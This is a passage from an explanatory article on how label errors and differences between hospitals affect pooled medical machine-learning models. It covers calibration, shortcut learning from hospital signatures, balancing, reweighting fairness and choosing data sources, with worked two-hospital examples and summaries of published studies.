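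The most direct check is to have a trusted panel re-read a sample of the labels. If B's sensitivity is 0.60, about 9.3 percent of its negative labels belong to ill patients. If its sensitivity is 0.95 and its prevalence 12.5 percent, the figure is about 0.7 percent. In 100 negative cases, the panel would expect to find about nine missed patients in the first situation and perhaps one in the second.

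We learn less from repeat readings by B's own staff. Suppose two readers independently label the same 1,000 patients. If 200 patients are ill and each reader catches 60 percent of them, with independent misses, about 72 patients get two positive labels. If instead 125 are ill and each reader catches 95 percent, about 113 do. The difference helps distinguish careless labeling from a healthier population. But if 200 are ill and both readers follow the same strict rule, they miss the same 80 patients and agree on about 120 positives, which looks much more like a healthier population than like missed cases. Only an outside reader or an agreed written rule would reveal the difference in convention.

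Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, had doctors re-read 10,334 patient charts from ten German hospitals and compared their diagnoses with the hospitals' billing codes. The rate of severe sepsis was 1.4 percent of admissions according to the codes and 3.3 percent according to the chart review. The codes' specificity was 99.8 percent, so the gap came from missed cases. Their sensitivity ranged from 10.7 percent at one hospital to 58.5 percent at another, so two hospitals with identical patients could have recorded very different rates. The reviewers could see any codes written in the charts and may have agreed with them too readily, in which case the true sensitivities would be even lower.

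Later outcomes can also help, but only if developers have them for patients with negative labels too. In the German study, 41.9 percent of patients with a code for severe sepsis died, compared with 27.8 percent of all patients identified by chart review. The hospitals had evidently missed milder cases more often, so anyone who followed only the coded patients would have overestimated how deadly sepsis is. The codes were also a poor basis for comparing hospitals, since risk-adjusted death rates calculated from them had almost no correlation (0.09) with those calculated from the charts.

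Without new information, a developer has to rely on assumptions. For example, a developer can train a model on hospital A's data and count how many of B's patients it flags. If it flags about as many as at A, B is probably missing cases. This works only if the disease looks the same at both hospitals and the model isn't affected by a different scanner. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, argue that for any dataset one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit it equally well. Any statistical method meant to separate bad labels from different patients must therefore rely on an assumption about how the data arose, even if its designers never state it.

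### Eleven consultants and the same 60 cases

When annotators all label the same cases, differences between their labels can't be due to differences between patients. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, used ratings from 11 intensive care consultants at Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow, who had each rated the same 60 hourly patient snapshots on a scale from A (fairly stable) to E (severely unstable). Each snapshot gave the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, oxygen supply and doses of two drugs that support the circulation. The team trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings, mostly using random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

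Agreement was only fair in internal validation on the Glasgow data, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. The models then rated 2,600 snapshots from HiRID, a database from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. Half were taken within an hour before the patient left intensive care alive, and half within an hour before the patient died. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was lower for the patients about to leave (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than for those about to die (0.267).

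The team also measured how well each model predicted its own consultant's ratings on cases held back from training, which they call learnability. The micro-averaged F1 scores, roughly the share of correct predictions, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A low score may mean that the consultant rated inconsistently, but a complicated rule applied consistently would also be hard to learn from 60 cases.

Two consultants with high learnability scores who still disagree are probably following different rules. Consultant C2 gave 10 percent of the cases an E and 3.3 percent a C, while C8 gave 1.7 percent an E and 36.7 percent a C. Both consultants' labels were among the most learnable, yet the kappa between their models on the Swiss data was only 0.27. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that such differences may be valid and clinically useful. If so, a developer shouldn't remove them as noise.

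Hospitals often settle disagreements by deferring to a senior doctor or taking a majority vote. The study found no reliable "super expert", but its test was indirect because the ratings were anonymous and didn't show who was senior. The team instead checked whether the models with the highest learnability also did best on the Swiss data. The correlation was 0.51 in the main test. In another test, which used several hours of data per patient, it was 0.64 with strict scoring and −0.51 with lenient scoring. This is weak evidence about senior doctors either way, because there were only 11 models and the correlation in the second test changed sign with the scoring rule.

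A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants did badly, scoring 0.254 on the Swiss data. When the vote included only consultants with a learnability above 0.7, the score rose to 0.438, better than almost every individual consultant's model.

This comparison depends heavily on how the team scored the answers. The Swiss database has no severity ratings, so they counted A as correct for a patient who left alive within the hour and E as correct for one who died. They always counted B, C and D as wrong. Discharge and death are imperfect proxies for severity because, as the researchers note, many stable patients stay longer than an hour and many patients who arrive in state E don't die within the hour. The scoring also favors doctors who readily use the ends of the scale. The models for C2 and C4, two of the most learnable consultants, also predicted the most discharges correctly,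 so selecting for learnability may have worked partly because it picked doctors who often gave an A.

The further test supports this suspicion. The team combined five hourly ratings for each of 1,064 patients. Under the lenient scoring, an average of C or better counted as a discharge and D or worse as a death. The selected vote then beat the full vote only slightly. Average agreement about the patients who died was also much higher than under strict scoring (kappa 0.587 versus 0.327). Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about when to use the extreme ratings.

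The small sample is another reason for caution. C8 gave only one of the 60 cases an E, so a model has almost nothing from which to learn how C8 uses that label. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models performed poorly and call for a larger study. They also plan to repeat some cases within the set to measure each doctor's consistency directly. The evidence that the consultants disagreed is strong, but the advice to select learnable annotators needs testing with more cases and a better measure of severity.

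### Whether discounting a hospital is fair to its patients

Many methods for noisy data use the model's loss on a hospital's data to estimate how reliable its labels are. If the hospital's patients are unusual or very ill, the loss can be high even though the labels are right, because the model has seen few similar cases. If the method then reduces the hospital's influence, the model learns even less about these patients and the loss stays high. Hospitals that serve minority groups are at particular risk if the rest of the pool contains few patients like theirs. Capstick and colleagues point out that both noise-handling methods and ordinary training can produce this kind of bias.

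Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, studied the problem using brain CT scans and images of skin disease. They divided each dataset among 20 simulated hospitals, degraded the images at four of them to create "rare" data, and flipped labels at some of the others. The hospitals with rare data and those with flipped labels both had high losses, in overlapping ranges.

The team then added a noise-robust method to each of four training methods designed to help poorly served hospitals. On the skin images, worst-group accuracy fell in all four cases, by 3 to 25 points, with the largest drop from 48.0 to 22.7 percent. In the equivalent test on the brain scans, accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points in three cases and rose by half a point in the fourth. Degraded images are a crude stand-in for minority patients, but the experiment shows that protecting against noise can reduce accuracy for an unusual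 group.

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested noise-aware training on everyday photographs, where 30 percent of the examples formed a minority group. The majority group's calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) held up as long as fewer than a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the minority group's calibration was sensitive even to low error rates. The noise-aware methods therefore helped the larger group more, though this doesn't mean that ordinary training would have served the minority better.

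Wrong labels can harm the patient group they come from, so keeping every hospital at full weight isn't necessarily fairer. Jones and Glocker changed 25 percent of the positive labels in one patient group to negative, in 11 combinations of medical dataset and patient characteristic. Accuracy didn't fall significantly when the images gave little clue to the group. When a classifier could identify the group with an AUC above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

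The two hospitals help to explain this result. A model's prediction for a scan combines what it has learned about each hospital, according to how likely the scan is to come from there:

$$P(\tilde y = 1 \mid x) = \sum_s P(\tilde y = 1 \mid x, s)\, P(s \mid x)$$

Suppose that hospitals A and B are the same size and a patient certainly has the disease. If the scan doesn't indicate which hospital it came from, the model predicts the average of 0.95 and 0.60, or 0.775. If it does, the model predicts 0.95 for a patient at A and 0.60 for one at B. Giving B a tenth of the weight wouldn't necessarily help, because a flexible model that can distinguish B's scans from A's could still learn 0.60 for them, so B's patients need better labels.

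A method can also answer the fairness objection by judging individual examples instead of whole hospitals. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) sets the weights using a small, carefully checked dataset that records each example's group. The method gave most correctly labelled minority examples more weight than majority ones, and gave almost all mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40 percent of labels corrupted. The tests used benchmarks such as CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so they don't show that the method would work as well on hospital data. The method also needs trustworthy labels for the minority group, which a pool may lack.

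Most experiments also make the task easier than it would be in practice by flipping labels at the same rate in every group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a harder test of a situation it describes as previously overlooked, where up to 60 percent of labels are wrong in minority groups and none are wrong in the others. A hospital with both unusual patients and poor labels would be closer to this test than to the usual ones.

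Wu and colleagues try to separate rare data from wrong labels by also measuring, without using the labels, how clearly the model's internal features divide a hospital's cases into clusters. When the loss is high, poorly separated clusters suggest difficult cases and well-separated clusters suggest wrong labels. On the skin images, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 54.4 percent, compared with 37.8 percent for ordinary federated training. The test suited the method because degrading an image tends to blur the clusters. A hospital with clear scans and a different labelling convention would probably look mislabelled, so someone would still need to re-read a sample of its cases before giving its data less weight.

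## What happens to a model that ignores where its data came from

In the two-hospital example, hospital A's readers label 95 percent of ill patients positive, while hospital B's label only 60 percent positive. If a model is trained on both sets of labels without the source column, the result depends on whether it can predict the hospital from the scan.

### One score for both hospitals, or two

An unmistakable case of the disease scores 0.775 at both hospitals if their scans look the same, but 0.95 at A and 0.60 at B if a flexible model can learn each hospital's labelling habit separately. The scores of less certain patients shrink in proportion:

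| True probability of disease | Either hospital, if scans look the same | Hospital A, if scans differ | Hospital B, if scans differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.775 | 0.950 | 0.600 |
| 80% | 0.624 | 0.764 | 0.484 |
| 50% | 0.398 | 0.485 | 0.310 |
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Suppose doctors follow up every patient who scores at least 0.7. If the model can tell the hospitals apart, they follow up patients at A whose true probability of disease is at least 73 percent, but nobody at B, where even patients certain to have the disease score only 0.60. If the model can't tell the hospitals apart, the cut-off corresponds to a true probability of 90 percent at both. Some of A's patients then miss follow-up because of B's labels, so hiding the hospital from the model spreads the harm to A without removing it at B.

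A lower cut-off of 0.5 catches the certain cases everywhere but still treats the hospitals unequally. With separate scores, a patient needs a true probability of 52 percent to be flagged at hospital A and 83 percent at hospital B.

None of this shows up in an AUC calculated at each hospital, because the model still ranks the patients there in the right order. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that many kinds of label noise preserve this ranking, including errors at a constant rate within each class and some kinds where readers err more often on borderline patients. For the constant-rate case, *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) describes choosing a decision threshold as the only remaining difficulty.

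Ranking patients from both hospitals together can put them in the wrong order. A patient at hospital B who certainly has the disease scores 0.60, lower than a patient at hospital A with a 63 percent chance of having it.

### The hospital becomes a clue

Unequal labelling also makes the hospital a predictor of the label. Hospital A records 20.6 percent of its patients as positive and hospital B records 13.6 percent, so the odds of a positive label are about 1.65 times as high at A, although the disease is equally common at both. This correlation is spurious because it holds in the training pool but has nothing to do with the disease. A model that recognises A's scanner can reduce its training loss by giving all of A's patients higher scores.

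Real differences between hospitals create the same kind of link between source and label, even if every label is right. In Schuler and Schuler's pooled data on mouse skulls, the study a mouse came from predicted whether it was a mutant as well as the neural network did. The network misclassified 4 percent of the control mice from studies that had contributed only controls, but 68 percent of those from studies that had also contributed mutants. On the nine studies with both kinds of mice in the test set, its specificity was 32.1 percent and its AUC was 0.729, compared with 79.6 percent and 0.927 on the full set.

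A model that ignores where its data came from can make mistakes that look like findings. Schuler and Schuler trained a second network to identify the mutated gene, and in 18 of its 20 errors it confused genes that one study had examined in the same strain of mice. Laboratories tend to study related genes together, so a reader could easily have taken these errors as evidence that the mutations change the skull in similar ways.

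### Adding a second hospital's X-rays

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested whether adding a second hospital's data improves a model. They used only the frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and PadChest, between 100,000 and 243,000 images per collection. The nine yes-or-no labels were seven diseases, "any of the seven" and "no finding". For each label, they trained a network on one hospital's images and tested it on held-out images from that hospital and a second one. They then added the second hospital's training images, trained again and repeated the test. Four starting hospitals, three possible partners for each and nine labels make 108 settings.

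The study measured worst-group accuracy across four groups: patients with and without the label at each hospital. The added data came from one of the test hospitals, which should have been the best case for pooling, yet worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 settings (43 percent). When the researchers cut the combined dataset to the size of the original, so that any benefit had to come from variety, accuracy fell in 51 percent of settings.

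Compton and colleagues attribute the declines to differences in disease rates between the datasets. Edema (fluid in the lungs) is labeled positive in 26.0 percent of the CheXpert images but only 1.2 percent of the PadChest images. A model could exploit this by predicting "edema" for every image that looks like CheXpert and "no edema" for every one that looks like PadChest. It would be right about CheXpert patients with edema and PadChest patients without it, and wrong about everyone else. A model that partly relies on this kind of shortcut should therefore gain accuracy in the groups that the shortcut gets right and lose it in the others. This happened in 37 of the 47 declines (79 percent).

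The pattern is good evidence of a hospital shortcut, but not proof. Adding a hospital also changes the overall share of ill patients, which can by itself raise accuracy in some groups and lower it in others. In 44 of the 47 declines, the worst group was one that a model using the shortcut would misclassify. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true in 92 of all 108 settings, including many where pooling had helped. Ill patients at a hospital with few of them are likely to be a model's weakest group anyway.

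The size of the effect also fits the explanation. For most diseases, adding a hospital's data reduced accuracy more the rarer the disease was at that hospital relative to the original one. Predictions based on the ratio of the two hospitals' disease rates, adjusted for the disease, had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes in accuracy. Adding the NIH collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 59 percent of settings, while adding MIMIC-CXR did so in 33 percent.

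Whether extra data helped also depended on the disease. It almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and often hurt with pneumonia, even though the rates of both differ widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, which makes signs of the source hospital more useful to the model. Many of these models did very badly on their worst group, with a median worst-group accuracy of only 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia.

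Models can very easily identify the hospital a chest X-ray came from. A simple linear classifier trained on the internal features of disease networks named the hospital correctly almost every time, even for hospitals whose images were not used to train the network. The same features predicted disease with only 70 to 80 percent accuracy. Another network, trained to recognise hospitals from the central 8 by 8 pixels of an X-ray, separated MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from the other two collections with 99.6 percent accuracy. In pathology, *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports that breast cancer slides also form clear clusters by hospital in the features of large pretrained models.

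The Compton team mentions differing labelling methods only as one possible reason why diseases behaved differently, and the experiment doesn't show that wrong labels caused the declines. But its disease rates are recorded rates, mostly produced by software that reads reports, so some of the gap between two hospitals could come from labelling, like the gap between A and B. The shortcut would work the same way whether the gap came from labelling or from real differences in disease, but the remedy would differ, because only mislabelled patients need new labels.

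Compton and colleagues cite an earlier pneumonia study in which pooling two sources raised average accuracy and AUC. Worst-group accuracy is a demanding measure and can fall even when those two rise, because a model can improve for most patients while getting worse for a small group.

Some pooled datasets show little sign of a problem when a model isn't given the source of its data. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used 7.5 million results from four American medical centres to predict which antibiotics would work against an infection. Most of the labels were laboratory measurements, but the share inferred by rules ranged from 7.1 percent at one centre to 21.4 percent at another. Adding the patient's centre as an input changed the median AUC by less than 0.001. However, the team calculated these AUCs within each centre, where raising or lowering every patient's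 score by the same amount has no effect. The result suggests that the model could rank patients within a centre without that input, but it doesn't show that the model's probabilities were equally accurate at every centre.

### Why balancing doesn't always help

A common remedy is to give every hospital the same share of ill patients, so that the hospital no longer predicts the label. Compton and colleagues did this by removing healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate of illness until the two rates matched. In the 47 settings where adding a second hospital had done harm, the balanced pool did better than the unbalanced one 45 times, but better than the single hospital only 33 times. In the other 14, using the single hospital alone worked at least as well as balancing. In the 61 settings where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times.

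Balancing can lower worst-group accuracy partly because it discards data. PadChest has about 1,230 images labelled with edema among its 100,000. To match CheXpert's edema rate of 26 percent, a developer could keep only about 4,700 PadChest images, losing the other 95 percent. Compton and colleagues found that balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 27 percent of settings when the dataset's size could change, and in 16 percent when they held it constant.

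Lost data can't explain all of the failures. Compton and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that disease and hospital can stay linked within an image even if they are unrelated across the whole pool. Suppose haze on an X-ray can come from either edema or an old scanner at one hospital. In a balanced pool, knowing only the hospital doesn't help predict edema. But if an image is hazy, knowing it came from the old scanner makes edema less likely, because the scanner could explain the haze. The model can therefore still benefit from guessing the hospital, and some of its guesses will be wrong.

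The theory predicts problems when the hospital can't be identified perfectly from the images. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the hospital could be identified from the atelectasis model's features with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent for other labels. This result is consistent with the theory, but it comes from only one of nine labels.

Balancing the hospitals' recorded rates can also mislead when the labels are wrong. To raise hospital B's recorded rate from 13.6 to 20.6 percent, a developer would have to drop about 39 percent of its negative patients. Some of the remaining negatives are ill patients whom B's readers missed, so B's true rate of disease would rise to about 25.5 percent while A's stayed at 20. An unmistakable case would still score only about 0.71 at B, compared with 0.95 at A.

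### When errors average out

Suppose readers flip 20 percent of all labels at random, in both directions. A patient with true probability $p$ of disease then gets a positive label with probability

$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p$$

A patient who is certainly ill scores 0.8, one who is certainly healthy scores 0.2, and one with an even chance of being ill stays at 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, doctors would make the same decisions as they would with perfect labels. Menon and colleagues proved that this holds even if the flip rate varies from patient to patient, provided it is below one half and doesn't depend on whether the patient is truly ill.

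Random flips still increase the number of patients needed for a given precision. They shrink the difference between ill and healthy patients from 1 to 0.6, and the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that difference, so it becomes about 2.8 times as large. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* also describes random noise as increasing the need for data, and adds that random noise in the test labels can make a model look worse than it is.

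The cut-off of 0.5 is a special case. A screening programme might follow up anyone with at least a 10 percent risk. With these labels, even healthy patients score 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.1 would flag everyone. The programme would need a cut-off of 0.26 to find the patients whose true risk is at least 10 percent.

Hospital B's errors mostly run in one direction, so training on more of its data only brings the model's score for an unmistakable case closer to 0.60.

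Labeling errors do the most harm when they depend on something visible in the image. Suppose again that B's readers catch 95 percent of obvious cases but only 25 percent of early ones, with 100 patients of each kind. A model that can distinguish the two would give even clear signs of early disease a score of only 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.5 would miss all 100 early cases. If B's readers had missed the same number of cases at random, their sensitivity would be 60 percent for both kinds. Unmistakable cases, early or obvious, would then score 0.6, and the same cut-off would catch them. Labeling errors from two hospitals with the same overall sensitivity can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

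Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, compared the two kinds of error using outlines of brain tumours on MRI. They damaged the training outlines in several ways and measured how far the Dice overlap fell on clean test images:

| Damage to the training outlines | Fall in Dice overlap |
|---|---|
| Small random distortions | None measurable |
| Unrealistically large random distortions | 4 to 6 percent |
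| A random part removed, varying in size and position | None |
| The left half always removed | 5 to 8 percent |
| Every outline shifted by 5 pixels | About 10 percent |
| Every outline shifted by 30 pixels | 27 to 53 percent, depending on the model |

Attaching outlines to the wrong images did more harm than deleting those images from the training set.

The comparison somewhat understates the harm from random errors. The software distorted each outline in a new random way every time it loaded it, so the model trained on many outlines of the same tumour, centred on the correct one. A hospital normally supplies only one outline per tumour, so its errors have to average out across patients.

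Classification experiments show a similar contrast. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* includes a test on patches of bowel tissue in nine classes. With half the labels replaced at random, an ordinary network reached 93.8 percent accuracy. When half were instead replaced with plausible wrong labels, chosen for each image using another model's predictions, accuracy reached only 76.6 percent. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the figures were 94.4 percent for random errors and 93.3 percent for image-dependent ones, so the type of error mattered mainly when errors were very common. All four figures are peaks, reached before the network began to memorise the wrong labels.

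### How much noise models tolerate

Experiments on real medical labels have produced different results on how much label noise a model can tolerate. In an early experiment, *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) collected 15,783 chest X-rays from two Korean hospitals and confirmed each diagnosis with a CT scan. They then flipped between 1 and 32 percent of the training labels. Flipping 2 percent lowered the AUC by 0.097, a statistically significant drop. On samples of the same size from the NIH and CheXpert collections, the AUC didn't fall significantly until they had flipped 32 percent.

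Jang and colleagues concluded that the public labels were already so noisy that a little more noise made no visible difference. Three doctors who checked samples agreed with 61 to 84 percent of the public labels. A radiologist agreed with 65 to 81 percent. But on a second reading of the CheXpert images, the radiologist gave the same answer only 56 percent of the time, so these checks are unreliable too.

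Another possible explanation is that the public test sets had the same kind of labels as the training sets, and wrong test labels pull any AUC towards 0.5. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random and the classes were about equal in size, a true drop of 0.10 would appear as 0.05. The results for the Korean data also look unstable, since the AUC fell by 0.197 with 16 percent of labels flipped but only 0.176 with 32 percent. The team used one type of network, trained it for only 20 passes through the data and called for repeated runs. The experiment gives reason to distrust apparent robustness on public datasets, but it is not good evidence that 2 percent noise ruins a model.

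*Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models* addresses unequal sources more directly. Software extracted labels from pathology reports at two hospitals, and at least one label was wrong on 25 percent of the slides from Catania and 15 percent of those from Radboud. The researchers trained one network on these labels and another on manual ones, then tested both on the mislabelled slides against the correct labels. The network trained on the software's labels was 81.7 percent accurate for Catania and 83.5 percent for Radboud, while the one trained on manual labels reached 83.1 and 85.1 percent.

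The network had evidently not just copied the software's mistakes, even on slides from its own training and validation data. Radboud had fewer wrong labels than Catania but a larger gap in F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms (0.571 against 0.627 for Radboud, 0.579 against 0.599 for Catania). The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the errors do.

In *Good Enough?*, published at the MICCAI medical imaging conference in October 2026, Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (2025) took four datasets of 100 to 5,200 CT scans and replaced the original organ outlines with those drawn by seven different programs. The Dice overlap with the originals ranged from 0.39 to 0.95. They trained the same network on each version and tested it against the original outlines.

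Better labels generally gave better models, but with diminishing returns. On the two smallest datasets, improving labels that were already good still helped considerably. On the largest, performance levelled off early, which Jaus and colleagues take as a sign that quantity can compensate for imperfect labels. But the datasets also cover different organs, which could also help explain the difference.

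The results changed when the network was pretrained on the noisy labels and then trained further on a separate dataset with clean labels. Pretraining helped in most cases, and the quality of its labels made no consistent difference. Even models pretrained on outlines from the least accurate program did about as well as the others. A developer with one small, carefully labelled dataset could therefore use unreliable sources for pretraining and save the experts' time for the final stage.

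But each version of a dataset had labels from a single program, so the experiment changed label quality for the whole pool rather than for one hospital within it. It didn't test whether a model would learn a different pattern for each source.

### A fetal ultrasound model that drew nothing

In *Mask-HybridGNet*, Gaggion, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline the fetal head in ultrasound images, using three public datasets (HC18, JNU-IFM and PSFHS). One model, nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining structures in medical images, had a Dice overlap of only 0.356 on the JNU-IFM test images after training on all three datasets. At first sight, this looks like a severe failure of pooling.

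The same program trained on JNU-IFM alone also scored 0.356, so the trouble was there before anyone pooled the data. Versions that had never seen a JNU-IFM image did far better:

| nnU-Net's training data | Tested on HC18 | Tested on JNU-IFM | Tested on PSFHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 0.976 | 0.356 | 0.804 |
| HC18 only | 0.978 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| JNU-IFM only | 0.952 | 0.356 | 0.710 |
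| PSFHS only | 0.930 | 0.810 | 0.872 |

Gaggion and colleagues blame inconsistent annotation in the training data. If annotators outline a structure in some images and leave it out of others, a program that classifies each pixel can't learn a clear rule for when to draw it. They report that nnU-Net drew nothing at all on some images. A model that drew nothing on five images in eight and scored 0.95 on the rest would average 0.356. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by completing the annotations and retraining.

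The pooled results are consistent with the idea that a model can learn to process each source differently. The pooled nnU-Net did as badly on JNU-IFM as if it had been trained on that dataset alone, but its score on HC18 barely dropped. Some of the harm may have spread to PSFHS, where it scored 0.804 instead of 0.872.

Gaggion and colleagues' own model reached 0.951 on JNU-IFM when trained on the same pool. They credit its success to representing the head as a closed loop of points, which means it always draws an outline. Its loss also skips any structure that an image's annotators didn't mark, whereas a model that treats unmarked pixels as background learns that the structure is absent. This resembles the earlier choice between ignoring findings that a hospital never recorded and counting them as negative.

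### Calibration and missed diagnoses

Wrong labels distort both a model's probabilities and the usual check on their calibration. Suppose a model gives every patient the true probability of disease, and hospital B tests the model against the hospital's own labels. Only 48.4 percent of the patients with an 80 percent risk would have a positive label, so the model would seem to overestimate their risk. A developer who adjusted the model to match the labels would replace the correct estimate of 80 percent with 48.4 percent.

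Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that this bias generally doesn't disappear with more test patients, or with averaging or majority voting over several annotators' labels. In their experiments, recalibrating a model to noisy labels could make its true calibration worse. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also found that label noise affects calibration methods more than network training. This makes sense because training can preserve the order of patients even when the labels are noisy, while calibration fits the scores directly to how often the labels are positive.

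The reverse mistake, learning B's labelling habit, is more dangerous. The model gives clear cases a score of 0.60, and 60 percent of those patients do have a positive label, so it tests as perfectly calibrated on B's data. If all 200 of B's ill patients were clear cases, a cut-off of 0.7 would miss them all, including the 120 whom B's readers caught. Rafferty and Rajan warn of this problem in public X-ray collections, where a model can do well against flawed labels and then fail in hospitals that judge it by radiologist consensus.

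Adjusting the model to treat the hospitals equally isn't a safe fix either. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) found that when label error rates differ between groups of people, imposing a fairness rule without allowing for those differences can make a model less accurate and less fair.

Adjusting to each hospital's rate of disease works better, as long as that rate is right. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues shift each prediction according to the difference between the local rate and the rate in the training data:

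$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{local}}) = \text{logit}(p_{\text{model}}) - \text{logit}(\pi_{\text{train}}) + \text{logit}(\pi_{\text{local}})$$

Here $\text{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$. In tests that left out one medical centre at a time, the method reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates in 15 of 20 cases, and in 4 of the 5 where the centre's rate of antibiotic resistance differed most from the rate in the training data.

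The method assumes the hospitals differ only in how common the condition is. Hospital B's true rate is 20 percent, the same as A's, so an accurate model needs no adjustment there. If B entered its recorded rate of 13.6 percent instead, the formula would lower a correct prediction of 80 percent to about 72 percent.

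## Choosing which sources to train on

A developer can avoid some of this harm by leaving a source out before training, but it is hard to know which one. Adding a source gives the model more examples, which makes its estimates steadier, but those examples usually resemble the target hospital's patients less than the hospital's own records do.

Adding records from another hospital reduces random error but can introduce bias. Suppose a hospital with a death rate of 10 percent estimates that rate from 100 of its own records. The estimate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. Adding 900 records from a hospital with a death rate of 11 percent cuts the typical error to about 1.3 points. If the second hospital's rate is 14 percent, the typical error instead rises to about 3.8 points, and adding more of that hospital's records won't reduce it. The same trade-off applies to a prediction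 model, although it has far more to estimate than one rate.

### Twelve American hospitals

Shen and colleagues measured the effect in eICU, a public database of intensive care records from 208 American hospitals. They used the 12 hospitals with the most patients and chose a standard task, 24-hour mortality prediction. Each hospital supplied 1,500 stays for training and 400 for testing. For every pair of hospitals, they trained one model on the target hospital's own stays and another on those plus 1,500 stays from the other hospital, then tested both on the target hospital's test stays.

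The result depended heavily on the pair of hospitals. With logistic regression, data from hospital 443 (eICU identifies hospitals only by number) raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. That loss is too small to mean much alone. Death rates at most of the hospitals were between 5 and 10 percent, so a test set of 400 contains only about 20 to 40 deaths. The team averaged over repeated runs, which reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

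Losses can be much larger when a developer adds a source for its positive cases only. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes a case study that started with NLBSD, a screening collection, and added abnormal mammograms from two other collections. The AUC on NLBSD fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. Because every added image was abnormal, an image's collection predicted its label even more strongly than the hospital did in Compton and colleagues' X-rays.

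Whether a source helps also depends on where the model will be used. In a non-medical test, Shen and colleagues trained models to predict income using 4,000 records from South Dakota, then added 12,000 from California. The added records made logistic regression about 2.5 percentage points less accurate for South Dakotans. On a test set drawn from both states, its accuracy rose from 76.8 to 78.4 percent.

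### A classifier that tries to tell two hospitals apart

Testing every combination of sources quickly becomes impractical. A hospital with 11 possible partners has 2,047 combinations to choose from, and it would need the partners' data before it could test any of them. *Hierarchical Dataset Selection for High-Quality Data Sharing* (2025) defines the general problem as finding, among datasets arranged in groups, the subset that most improves a local model over training on local data alone.

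Shen and colleagues looked for a cheaper guide. They mix patients from a candidate hospital $P$ and the target hospital $Q$, then train a logistic classifier to guess where each patient came from. If $s(x)$ is the probability it gives to $P$, the score is the average over the candidate's patients:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} s(x)$$

A score near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the hospitals apart, and a score near 1 means the hospitals are very different. In one version, the classifier's inputs also include whether the patient died. The score calculated from 100 patients had a correlation of 0.97 with the score from 2,000, so a hospital could assess a partner from a small sample before negotiating for the rest of the data.

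The score is a weak predictor of the change in AUC. Their correlation was −0.30, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation. That correlation comes from an experiment in which the team trained a model on the candidate hospital alone and tested it at the target, rather than adding the candidate's data to the target's own. The changes in AUC from these two approaches had a correlation of 0.47. None of the differences between hospitals in age, sex, race or death rate correlated significantly with the change in AUC.

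Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, compared the score with the gain from adding a partner's data, which is what matters to a hospital buying data. Across the same 12 hospitals, the correlation was only about −0.18. Their main contribution is a way to compute the score under encryption, so neither hospital has to show its records to the other. Encryption barely changed the correlation.

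The score was still useful for picking partners. Adding the closest hospital improved the AUC at 10 of the 12 hospitals, and adding the closest two or three improved it at all 12. With three partners, the median gain was 0.020, compared with 0.008 to 0.014 when Fuentes and colleagues chose partners with a similar mix of races, sexes or ages. Part of this success is probably because a hospital with only 1,500 stays gains from almost any extra data. At hospital 243, the score was a poor guide, and choosing three partners at random might have been better.

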